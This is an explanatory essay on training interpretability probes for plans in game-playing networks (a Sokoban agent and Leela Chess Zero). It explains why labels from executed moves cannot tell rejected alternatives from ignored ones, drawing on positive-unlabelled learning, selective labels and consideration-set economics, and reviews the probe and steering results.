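# Probe training labels and the moves an agent considered but did not choose

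## What is a probe, and where do its labels come from when the subject is a plan?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from the internal numbers of a neural network. Linguists have used probes to look for grammar in language models, and more recently researchers have used them to look for plans in agents that play games. Plans pose an added difficulty. Suppose an agent comes to a junction and goes left. An observer with a record of everything the network computed before the turn might want to know what information it contains about the right-hand path. The network may have worked out where that path led and rejected it, or it may have turned left as a stock response to a familiar scene, without computing anything about the right. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses a similar junction to make the point that the two cases look the same from outside.

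A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, often with a separate list for each position in the input (such as each word of a sentence or each square of a board). To train a probe, researchers freeze the network and run it on many inputs. They store the activations from one layer and position, and pair each stored example with a label, which is the answer they want the probe to give. They then fit a classifier to these pairs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it.

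A probe's labels need not relate to the task the network learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, distinguishes the dataset used to train the network from the one used to train the probe. Someone has to supply the labels in the probe's dataset, and that choice determines which question the probe can be used to answer.

### Two networks that play games

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built an agent for games like this one, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step of the game to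 the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. A DRC(3,3) agent has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". The design includes no simulator of the game and no search procedure, so researchers want to know whether the agent learns to plan anyway. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) both examine DRC(3,3) agents on levels with four boxes and four targets. Bush and colleagues leave off the border of wall squares, so their boards measure 8 by 8 instead of the usual 10 by 10.

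Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. To study the network by itself, researchers drop the search and keep the policy network, which takes a single position and assigns a probability to every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps a list of 768 numbers for it. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of the two squares the piece leaves and lands on, so those squares are a natural place to look for information about the move.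 The network was trained on the results of searches run by an earlier model, but in these experiments it gets only one pass through its layers per position, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass.

### Linear and bilinear probes

The simplest probe gives one score to each possible answer. Let $g$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. For each class $k$ the probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ of the same length, and the score is

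$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

that is, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. In Bush and colleagues' agent each square has 32 activations per layer, and the questions they ask have five possible answers, so a probe that looks at one square at a time needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

Some questions concern a relation between two positions. If a player's first move lands on a certain square, where will the player's next move land? A bilinear probe scores pairs of positions. Jenner and colleagues give each candidate square $y$ the score

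$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_x + c,$$

where $h_x$ stands for the activations at the square where the first move lands, $h_y$ for those at the candidate square, and $c$ for a learned constant. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ each shorten a list of 768 numbers to 32, and the score is the dot product of the two short lists plus the constant. A softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one, then gives a probability for each of the 64 squares. The formula copies the one by which a transformer decides how much information to move from one position to another. Sion puts the same form to a different use. There, one side of the pair is an activation recorded just before a language model answers, and the other is a vector for the name of a candidate, so the list of candidates can change from one example to the next. A linear probe has its classes fixed in advance.

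These classifiers are kept very small because a big enough one could recover the map from the activations and solve the maze itself, so its accuracy would not show that the network had done so. A deterministic network's activations contain nothing that its inputs did not already determine, and the right-hand path is visible on the board. Alain and Bengio make the general point that layers never add information but put it into a form that is easier to use. Researchers therefore need comparisons to get evidence that the network has already done the work. Bush and colleagues train matching probes on the raw board. Jenner and colleagues train theirs a second time on a copy of Leela with random weights. Belinkov also describes control tasks, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real ones, its accuracy may come from memorising examples.

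### Labels before and after the fact

For many properties, the label can be computed from the input alone. In Sokoban, for example, a short program can check whether a box stands on a given square, and the answer is the same whichever agent is playing.

Bush and colleagues need a different kind of label. For each square, one label records whether the agent will step onto it again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction. A second records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The board alone doesn't determine these labels, so the researchers have to let the agent play the level to the end, then label every earlier step by what followed.

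Such labels change as the game goes on, because a square's label switches from a direction to "never" once the agent has crossed it for the last time. They are also specific to one agent. A differently trained network might take another route across the same board, and so might the same network earlier in its training, which is why Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved stage they examined.

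Chosen-only labels come solely from the moves or plan the agent executed. At the junction, the squares along the left-hand path get directions, and those along the right-hand path get "never" whether or not the network considered that path.

In chess, labels can come from outside the agent. The principal variation of a position is the best line of play for both sides, found by an engine or given as a puzzle's solution. Jenner and colleagues take theirs from the puzzle collection of the chess site Lichess. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. (They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.) Such a line exists before the network plays anything, but it may not be a line the network rejected. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela assigns at least half of its probability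 to each of the solving player's moves, so in their data the network would also play the puzzle's solution.

### Available, represented and considered alternatives

An available alternative is a move or plan that the agent could have taken. The rules of the game determine what is available, so identifying these alternatives doesn't require looking inside the network. For example, the right-hand path is available if it is open. A represented alternative is an unchosen move or plan that the activations carry information about. A considered alternative is a represented alternative that also influenced the choice.

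Suppose a probe can predict from the activations that the right-hand path ends at a wall, and does so more accurately than the comparisons above would lead us to expect if the probe were working out the answer itself. The path is then represented, but it counts as considered only if this information influenced the agent's decision to turn left. If it did, changing the information to indicate an exit instead of a wall should make the agent more likely to go right.

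Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Sion defines an unchosen continuation by the task alone and leaves open whether the network represents it, since an available path may leave no usable trace. Belinkov explains why evidence that a network represents a continuation does not show that the network considered it. Researchers train the probe after the network and for a different purpose, so a high score shows that the activations correlate with the label, but not that the network uses that correlation. Cruz (2025) gives the same warning about probes for future chess moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a follow-up to the work on Leela.

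A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear score cannot detect, or the test may have had too few examples. Sion treats a failure as a limit on what that probe could detect in those cases, and calls for positive controls, which check that the probe finds information known to be there.

Sion also distinguishes these claims from one that is easily confused with them, that the network worked through the alternative step by step before it acted. An agent could store a fact about the right-hand path, such as "dead end", and even act on it, without any such process. Here, calling an alternative "considered" means that it influenced the choice, whether or not the agent deliberated about it.

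### Activation patching and log-odds

Testing for influence means changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it to non-experts with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. In the third, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

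The chess version starts from a puzzle position and a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, so that the best move no longer works. Jenner and colleagues run Leela on the original position, replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy, and let the rest of the computation run. If Leela then gives the right move much less probability, the replaced activations held information that the output depended on.

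*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of the swap matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the right output alone, corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who patched only in that direction, one component at a time, would wrongly dismiss both. On a related problem, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out, for simplified networks, which interactions between two sites a researcher cannot detect by patching one site at a time.

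The choice of the second input matters as much, because patching can only detect information that differs between the two runs. If two mazes differ only to the left of the junction, swapping activations between them is a poor test of whether the right-hand path had any influence.

Researchers often measure the effect of a patch in log-odds. If the network gives a move probability $p$, the log-odds of that move are $\log(p/(1-p))$, with the natural logarithm. If a patch lowers the log-odds by 1.5, a move that had 50% (log-odds of 0) drops to about 18%, a loss of 32 percentage points. A move that had 95% drops only to about 81%, a loss of 14 points, although the patch had the same effect on the log-odds scale. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logarithmic measures over plain probabilities for this reason. The parts of a transformer mostly add to or subtract from the scores behind the probabilities,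 so the same contribution can change a move's probability by many percentage points or hardly any, depending on where the move started. Cruz describes a reduction in log-odds as a fall in log-probability, which is close but not identical. When a move goes from 50% to 18%, its log-probability falls by about 1.0 and its log-odds by 1.5.

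## Why do labels from executed moves treat a rejected move like an ignored one?

Chosen-only labels show which moves an agent passed over, but not whether it considered them first. A short equation shows why.

Let $h$ be the activations that a probe reads. For any move $k$,

$$P(k \text{ chosen} \mid h) = P(k \text{ considered} \mid h) \times P(k \text{ chosen} \mid k \text{ considered}, h).$$

This holds as long as the agent only plays moves it considered, so the played move counts as considered here, even if it is a stock response. The two factors on the right are the chance of consideration and the chance of selection.

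A probe trained on executed moves estimates the left-hand side. Suppose it gives the right-hand path at the junction a probability of 0.1. The agent may consider that path every time and take it one time in ten (1 × 0.1), or consider it one time in ten and take it whenever it does (0.1 × 1). Both habits produce the same labels in the same proportions, so recording more games doesn't help tell them apart. Leela's policy network outputs the product directly, so a researcher doesn't need a probe to get it. If the network gives a move 2%, it may have computed the move's consequences and rated them poor, or it may have barely processed the move.

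Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time*, study the same equation in medicine. A patient who is diagnosed after the records end looks just like a patient who never has the condition. Models of such records multiply the chance that a patient has the condition by the chance that doctors diagnose it before the records end. Weng and Engelhard point out that the model fits the data equally well if we scale one factor up and the other down by the same amount, or even swap the two.

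The chance of consideration is at least as large as the product, since the chance of selection is at most 1. If the agent is certain to play a move, both factors are 1. If the product is 0, at least one factor is 0, but it could be either. The product is 0 for a rejected move, which has a consideration chance of 1 and a selection chance of 0, and also for an ignored move, which has a consideration chance of 0.

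How much this matters in practice depends on how the network stores the information, as three made-up cases show.

### Case 1: separate codes

Suppose the activations contain two features for each move. Feature $c$ is 1 if the agent considered the move and 0 otherwise. Feature $s$ is 1 if the agent selected the move and 0 otherwise. The probe gives each move the score $w_c c + w_s s$, and training uses least squares to find the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels.

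Chosen-only labels equal $s$. A rejected move has features (1, 0) and label 0, so its score, $w_c$, must be 0 for a perfect fit. A played move has features (1, 1) and label 1, so $w_c + w_s$ must be 1, which makes $w_s$ equal to 1. Only the weights (0, 1) fit every example perfectly. If the researcher could label the same moves by $c$ instead, least squares would give (1, 0).

| Move | $c$ | $s$ | Score after training on $s$ | Score after training on $c$ |
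|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations are identical in the last two columns. The probe trained on $s$ misses the rejected move because training on rejected moves, each labeled 0, led it to disregard $c$. In Sokoban, the label "never" corresponds to this 0. If the training games had contained no rejected moves, $c$ and $s$ would always have been equal, and any weights that sum to 1 would have fit the labels. The smallest such weights are (0.5, 0.5), which would give a rejected move a score of 0.5.

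Real features are rarely this clean. Suppose played, rejected and ignored moves are equally common, and $s$ has random noise with a variance of 1/6. The best weights for predicting the true $s$ are then 0.25 on $c$ and 0.5 on the noisy $s$. Feature $c$ now helps because the noisy $s$ is unreliable on its own and the agent considered every move it played. On average, a played move scores 0.75, a rejected one 0.25 and an ignored one 0, so rejected moves score higher than ignored ones even though the labels still mark only the chosen moves.

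### Case 2: one graded code

A network might instead use a single feature whose strength is 0.9 for the played move, 0.6 for the rejected one and 0 for the ignored one. A cut-off at 0.75 separates the played move from the other two without error. The yes/no answers are then the same for the rejected and ignored moves, although their raw scores differ by 0.6.

Fitting a straight line with a constant term to the three labels by least squares gives scores of about 0.71, 0.43 and −0.14. A logistic probe, which converts its score to a probability, can make the difference harder to see. With a slope of 20 centred on the cut-off, the log-odds are 3, −3 and −15, which correspond to probabilities of 95%, 5% and about one in three million. The last two would look much the same on an ordinary plot. When examples are this easy to separate, further training keeps making the slope steeper unless the researcher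 limits it, so the 5% would shrink too, although the log-odds would still put the moves in the right order.

The rejected move gets 0.43 from the straight line only because a straight line can't fit the labels 1, 0 and 0 at these strengths. A flexible probe that fitted them perfectly would output 1, 0 and 0. Training a probe to predict executed moves more accurately can therefore remove the difference between rejected and ignored moves that a researcher is looking for.

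A move the agent ignored could also get an intermediate score such as 0.6, because the feature might respond to any move that resembles the played one. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the score with those of decoys, options that resemble real alternatives but that the agent has no reason to consider.

### Case 3: an early layer

Suppose the probe gives left and right 0.5 each at a layer where the network has not yet settled on a move. The activations may carry information about both moves, with a later layer deciding between them. Or they may already carry only one move, in a form that the probe can't read.

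For example, a linear probe can't read whether two features match. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and suppose the network goes left when they match and right when they differ. Neither feature predicts the move alone, so the best linear probe outputs 0.5 for every combination. Let $h$ be what a linear probe can read. Given $h$, each move's chance of being considered times its chance of being selected once considered is 1 × 0.5 under the first explanation, where the network considers both moves, and 0.5 × 1 under the second, where it considers only the move it makes.

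A more powerful probe could read the combination of $a$ and $b$, but this would not settle the general question, because the probe might predict the move by finishing the network's computation itself.

### Softmax against independent outputs

If the probe's output is a softmax over moves, the moves also compete, because their probabilities have to add up to one. Two moves can't both get 0.9, however strongly the activations indicate each one. The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Two moves get 0.5 each whether they both score 5 or both score −5. Independent yes/no outputs would give each move about 0.99 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

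In the bilinear probe for Leela, evidence for one landing square lowers the probability of the others. The Sokoban probes treat each square separately, so evidence for one path doesn't lower the probabilities of different squares along another.

Independent outputs don't solve the problem when only the chosen move is labelled positive. The agent plays one move per turn, so each example has one positive label. If left and right are each played half the time, the best independent outputs are again 0.5 and 0.5. Both moves could score near 1 in this format, but training on these labels penalises that.

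In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) measured how much this kind of labelling worsens image recognition. A photograph may show a dog, a chair and a cup, but they kept the label for only one object, picked at random. The standard treatment assumes that everything without a label is absent. On COCO, a collection of images with 80 object classes, a linear classifier trained with full labels scored 70.0 out of 100 on mean average precision. This metric measures how well the classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. With one label per image and the rest assumed absent, the classifier scored 62.3. With one positive label and all the correct negative labels, it scored 67.0, so wrongly assumed absences accounted for more than half of the drop.

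Leaving the unlabelled objects out of training doesn't work, as Cole and colleagues explain, because a classifier that sees only positive labels can fit them all by answering yes to everything. A probe trained only on played moves would have the same problem. Their best linear method on COCO estimated the missing labels during training and reached 66.3, but they gave it the average number of objects per image, computed from the full labels. The method also depended on every object present having the same chance of keeping its label, whereas an agent doesn't choose at random among the moves it considers.

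### Positive and unlabelled examples

The assumption of an equal chance comes from the field of learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, uses medical records as a leading example. These records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed, so a disease missing from the list may be absent or undiagnosed. For probes, the positive examples are the moves the agent considered, the labelled examples are the moves it played, and all other moves are unlabelled.

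In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), Elkan and Noto assume that every positive example has the same chance $e$ of getting a label. The missing factor is then a constant, and division removes it:

$$P(\text{considered} \mid h) = P(\text{chosen} \mid h) / e.$$

To estimate $e$, they train a classifier to predict whether an example is labelled, then average its output over labelled examples held out of training. Those examples are all positive, so the output falls below 1 only because some positives are unlabelled. In a synthetic test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled 20% of the positives and estimated $e$ as 0.1928 from 20 labelled examples.

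If an agent considers four moves each turn and picks one of them at random, $e$ is 0.25. A probe output of 0.25 then means the agent certainly considered the move, and 0.05 means there is a 20% chance that it did. A researcher who didn't know $e$ could still rank the moves correctly, since dividing by a constant doesn't change their order.

A competent agent picks the best candidate, so the moves it considers don't all have the same chance of being selected. If it considers two moves and always plays the better one, that move's chance is 1 and the other's is 0.

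To handle unequal chances, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) weights each labelled example by $1/e$, where $e$ is now that example's own chance of getting a label. An example with a chance of 0.5 stands for two positives, itself and one that went unlabelled. If the agent always rejects a kind of move, the chance is 0 and there are no labelled examples to weight. Chances slightly above 0 are also a problem, because a wrong estimate close to 0 can produce a large bias (*PUe*, 2026).

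A researcher also needs a way to obtain these chances. If one factor is known, the other can be found by division, a step that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives formally. When neither is known, Bekker and colleagues require the chance of labelling to depend on fewer variables than the property the classifier is meant to detect. Weng and Engelhard show how much this restriction matters in a simulation of 4,000 patients with four variables each, two that governed whether the patient had the condition and two that governed the time of diagnosis. When they restricted the labelling part of the model to the two variables that affected labelling, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on the true outcomes. When that part could use all four, the same method failed completely. To apply the restriction to a probe, a researcher would need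 to know in advance which activations affect selection among considered moves, which is close to what the probe was supposed to find out.

Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption that still keeps the ranking correct, which is that the chance of getting a label rises with the probability of being positive. Suppose one move has a 0.9 chance of consideration and a 0.8 chance of selection, while another has 0.5 and 0.2. The products, 0.72 and 0.10, rank the moves correctly even though 0.10 is far below the second move's 0.5 chance of consideration. An agent that spends most of its computation on promising moves might roughly satisfy this assumption. The exceptions are the rejected moves that most interest people who study planning, those the agent examines closely and refutes, such as a tempting chess sacrifice that fails to a quiet reply. That move has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, so it ranks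 below a move with a 0.5 chance of consideration and a 0.4 chance of selection, whose product is 0.2.

### Outcomes seen only for the action taken

A researcher may want a probe for something else, such as whether the right-hand path ends at a wall. If the labels come from the agent's own games, they exist only for paths it took. This is the selective labels problem, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) illustrates with lending, bail and hiring. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The bank knows it considered the applicants it turned down but not whether they would have repaid, whereas chosen-only labels don't show whether the agent considered the moves it didn't make.

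Reweighting can help if the agent sometimes varies its behaviour. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) studies choices among $k$ actions when only the chosen action's reward is visible. A standard correction divides each observed reward by the probability that the agent would take that action. If the agent goes right one time in ten, each outcome on the right counts ten times. The paper's own method reduces the problem to a series of yes/no classifications, and it provably loses at most $k - 1$ times the classifier's avoidable error in reward through poor choices. No other reduction of this type can guarantee a smaller loss, so the guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows.

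If the agent never goes right, there are no examples of that move to reweight. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an example of how badly training on the remaining data can go. The decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed threshold, which excludes 90% of the population. The parameter value that best fits the accepted cases and the value that best fits everybody are at opposite ends of the permitted range. Wei reports a similar contrast from earlier work on lending-type decisions, where data from a deterministic rule may prevent later rules from reaching the best one, while a rule that accepts everybody with some positive probability makes the best one learnable. A game-playing agent that always plays its top move is like the fixed threshold.

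In a game, unlike in lending, a researcher can go back and force the move the agent didn't make. The researcher then learns where that move leads, but still doesn't know how likely it is that the agent considered it, because a path can end at a wall whether or not the agent considered taking it.

### Consideration sets

Economists have worked on the chance of consideration itself. A shopper who buys the same brand every year may like it best or may not know of any other. The options among which a person actually decides are called the consideration set. In the approach that economists trace to Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, the probability of choosing $k$ is a sum over all the sets $G$ that contain it:

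$$P(k) = \sum_{G \ni k} P(G) \, P(k \mid G).$$

The product at the start of this section is a shorter way to write the same sum, because adding up $P(G)$ over the sets that contain $k$ gives the chance that the agent considers $k$.

Suppose an agent goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. It may always consider both paths and prefer left in 80% of cases. Or it may always prefer right, but consider only left 80% of the time and both paths the other 20%. The preferences differ, but the recorded moves are the same. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) makes only one assumption about the sets of options people consider, which is that each contains at least a known number of options, two or more. This gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer. If there is no limit on how often people consider only one option, the model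 rules out nothing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review that covers this literature, lists restrictions on preferences and on how the sets form, or richer data, as ways to narrow this range.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) proposes one such restriction. It assumes that removing an option a person has not noticed doesn't change which options they notice. If someone picks $x$, and removing the unchosen option $y$ makes them switch to $z$, then they must have noticed $y$. They also prefer $x$ to $y$, since they noticed both and picked $x$.

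At the junction, the equivalent test would be to wall off the right-hand path and see whether an agent that had been going left now does something else. The test will usually miss a rejected alternative, because an agent that weighs every path and takes the best one will keep going left after the right-hand path closes. For a neural network, a changed move is also doubtful evidence that the agent had considered the right-hand path, because the new wall changes the input and might change the move for reasons unrelated to the path behind it.

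*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) changes the attributes of options instead of removing them. If everyone with a default insurance plan compares every plan, raising the default's price by $100 should cause as much switching as cutting every rival's price by $100. People who look at rivals only when their own plan gets bad enough will react to the increase but not notice the cuts. Given one of several standard models of how consideration works, the size of this difference is enough to calculate the chance that people consider an option. In a laboratory test, people chose from known subsets of ten goods, and the method accurately recovered from their choices alone how often each good had been available.

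A comparable experiment on a game-playing agent would lengthen the left-hand path in some mazes and shorten the right-hand path by the same amount in others. A network that reacted only to changes in the left-hand path would probably not be comparing the two paths. This information comes from how choices change across altered mazes, combined with a model of the agent, so a dataset that pairs activations with executed moves on unaltered mazes doesn't contain it.

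Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also discuss studies that use eye tracking to find out which products people consider. They treat these measurements as correlates of consideration, not consideration itself, because a person can look at a product without weighing it in the decision. Similarly, an agent may represent a move without considering it.

### When "cannot reveal" is true

Suppose the activations determine which move the agent will play, the probe outputs the true probability of each move being played, and the researcher uses only this output. Every unchosen move then scores exactly zero, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish a rejected move from an ignored one. The strong claim holds under these conditions, but it concerns only the probe's output. The activations may still contain information about the rejected move, as they do in Case 1.

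The claim fails if the probe fits imperfectly and the network's encoding happens to leave a trace of the rejected move in the raw score, as with the noisy feature in Case 1 and the graded feature in Case 2. Whether a trace appears depends on the encoding, so its absence is weak evidence that the network ignored the move.

At a layer where the network has not yet settled on a move, a probe score above zero for a move sets a lower limit on the chance that the network considered it. The limit applies to the whole group of positions that the probe cannot distinguish. In Case 3 the limit is 0.5 for each of the two moves, which is compatible with a network that never considers both in the same position.

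Researchers can also add information the labels lack by assuming how the agent selects among the moves it considers, or by recording its choices under altered conditions. Any conclusion about rejected moves then depends on that assumption or extra data, and the conclusion can be wrong even if the probe predicts executed moves perfectly.

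## What have probes trained on executed plans found, and do they ever show an abandoned plan?

Probes trained on executed plans do sometimes show an abandoned plan. Bush and colleagues trained probes only on what a Sokoban agent went on to do, but early in a game those probes pick out routes that the agent later drops. They show the agent's plan at that moment, before it changes. It is harder to tell whether the agent ever holds two rival routes at once, and two papers on the same trained network reached different answers.

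### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues give each square two labels. Agent Approach Direction describes the agent's next move onto the square, and Box Push Direction describes the next push of a box off it. Each label is either one of four directions or NEVER, and the researchers assign both after the episode ends.

If the agent first plans to push a box down a short corridor, then abandons that plan and uses a longer corridor, the squares of the short corridor get the label NEVER from the first step onwards. A square in a far corner that no sensible plan would involve gets the same label.

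These labels describe squares on the board. Bush and colleagues also tried labels for time steps, training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from everything in a layer's memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest per-square ones, yet they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The choice between squares and time steps matters for alternatives because a list of moves in order has one slot for each step, whereas a map of arrows has room for two routes at once, at least where they don't share squares.

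### How well the probes predict what the agent does

The training data came from 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 board positions, and the test data from another 1,000 episodes. Separate probes for each layer read the agent's memory after the last of the three ticks in each step. A 1x1 probe uses only the activations at the square it is predicting, while a 3x3 probe also uses those of the eight surrounding squares, so it has nine times as many weights. The baseline probes have the same shape but read the raw board.

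Plain accuracy would be misleading because a probe could score well by predicting NEVER for every square. Judging by the baseline's results, roughly 80% of squares are NEVER for the agent's movements and 90% for the boxes'. Bush and colleagues therefore use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes, so NEVER has the same weight as any other class. The F1 score for a class such as "left" is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left".

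| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input roughly doubles the baseline's score but improves the network probes' scores only a little. The network evidently stores most of the information about a square at the matching position in its memory.

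The same results put a limit on how much of a rejected route these probes usually show. At layer 3, the 1x1 probe gives a direction to 1.4% of the squares labelled NEVER for the agent's movements, and to 0.9% of those labelled NEVER for the boxes'. On a board of 64 squares, that is on average less than one such square for each kind of label. Some of these squares may belong to routes the agent was about to drop, but the F1 score counts them all as mistakes.

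### Routes the agent later drops

To see a plan form, Bush and colleagues apply the trained probes at successive steps or ticks and draw an arrow wherever the prediction isn't NEVER. In one level, the arrows at the first tick take a box down through a corridor to the central target. This is the shortest route, but it can't work because the box would block the corridor and keep the agent from reaching the side it has to push from. Over the next few ticks, arrows along a longer route to the same target replace these. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for three ticks. One box can reach no other target, but the other can, and by the fifth tick its arrows lead elsewhere.

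Training did not remove the arrows in the first corridor, even though the labels treat them as errors. Suppose the activations at a square strongly encode "push right" in 100 cases. The agent later pushes a box right in 95 of them and drops the plan in the other five. If nothing in the activations yet distinguishes those five, the best possible probe gives "right" a probability of 0.95 in all 100 cases, including the five labelled NEVER. An abandoned plan is therefore visible as long as it looks like a plan the agent will keep. A probe that could predict the change of plan would be more accurate, but it would answer NEVER and hide the route. This differs from the graded-code case in the previous section, where the rejected move had a weaker version of the chosen move's code. The training data also come only from the last tick of each step, so the probes could not learn to ignore arrows that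 appear only at earlier ticks.

Once the plan has changed, the probe outputs NEVER for squares on the old route, just as it does for squares the agent never planned to use. A researcher who looked only at the activations just before the move would miss the abandoned route, and would need the sequence of decoded plans to see it.

An arrow that appears and then vanishes could be a probe error. The best evidence against this comes from levels where a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths, then forced the agent to stand still for up to five steps before its first move. In their examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan starts with the fatal push.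 During the extra steps, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the first box aside. Without the extra steps, the agent makes the fatal push and fails. So the early arrows match what the agent does when it has less time. The number of extra steps it needs to solve at least half of the levels rises from zero for corridors of length 2 to three for corridors of length 14, as we'd expect if the path grows a few squares at a time.

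The probes also work in levels where the agent cannot move, and which therefore could not be labeled from executed moves. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the decoded box plans still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the plans faded after many steps.

In other levels, the researchers removed a wall partway through the episode, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples. In the other two it stayed the same, and the probe gave no sign that the network represented the new route.

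All these examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand to make plans easy to see, so they show that abandoned plans can appear but not how often. The closest thing to a broad measurement is a test on 1,000 episodes in which the agent stood still for five steps, or 15 ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over those steps, so early plans differ more from what the agent ends up doing. But the score rises both when an arrow moves from a rejected route to the chosen one and when an arrow appears on a square that had none, so it doesn't distinguish abandoned plans from unfinished ones. To measure how often the network represents a tempting route that fails, a researcher could count the arrows on such routes and compare them with the arrows on decoy routes of the same length.

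### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a tool for editing the network. A 1x1 probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, the same length as the list of activations $g$ at a square. To push the network towards representing the square as class $k$, Bush and colleagues add one to the other:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in 200 where it could push one of the boxes along a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short option. To steer it onto the long one, the researchers added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made its first move along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison,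 they also tried random vectors of similar size.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often at steering the agent's path. At layer 3 they succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have worked often. Disturbing the short route at every step may sometimes be enough to steer the agent away from it, whatever the vector. The box result at layer 3 is a cleaner comparison because random vectors almost never worked there.

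When the researchers left out the NEVER part, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box route, so much of the effect on the agent's path came from suppressing the route the agent preferred.

These results are good evidence that the network represents chosen and unchosen routes in the same way. The probe learned its direction vectors from squares the agent went on to use, but adding one to a square the agent would otherwise have avoided makes the agent use that square. Similarly, decoders trained on the places an animal visits can transfer to places it is not visiting. The examples of decoded plans are further evidence. In an edited episode, the researchers added a direction to only the first square of the long route, but four steps in, the decoded arrows follow that route, so the network filled in the rest in its usual format.

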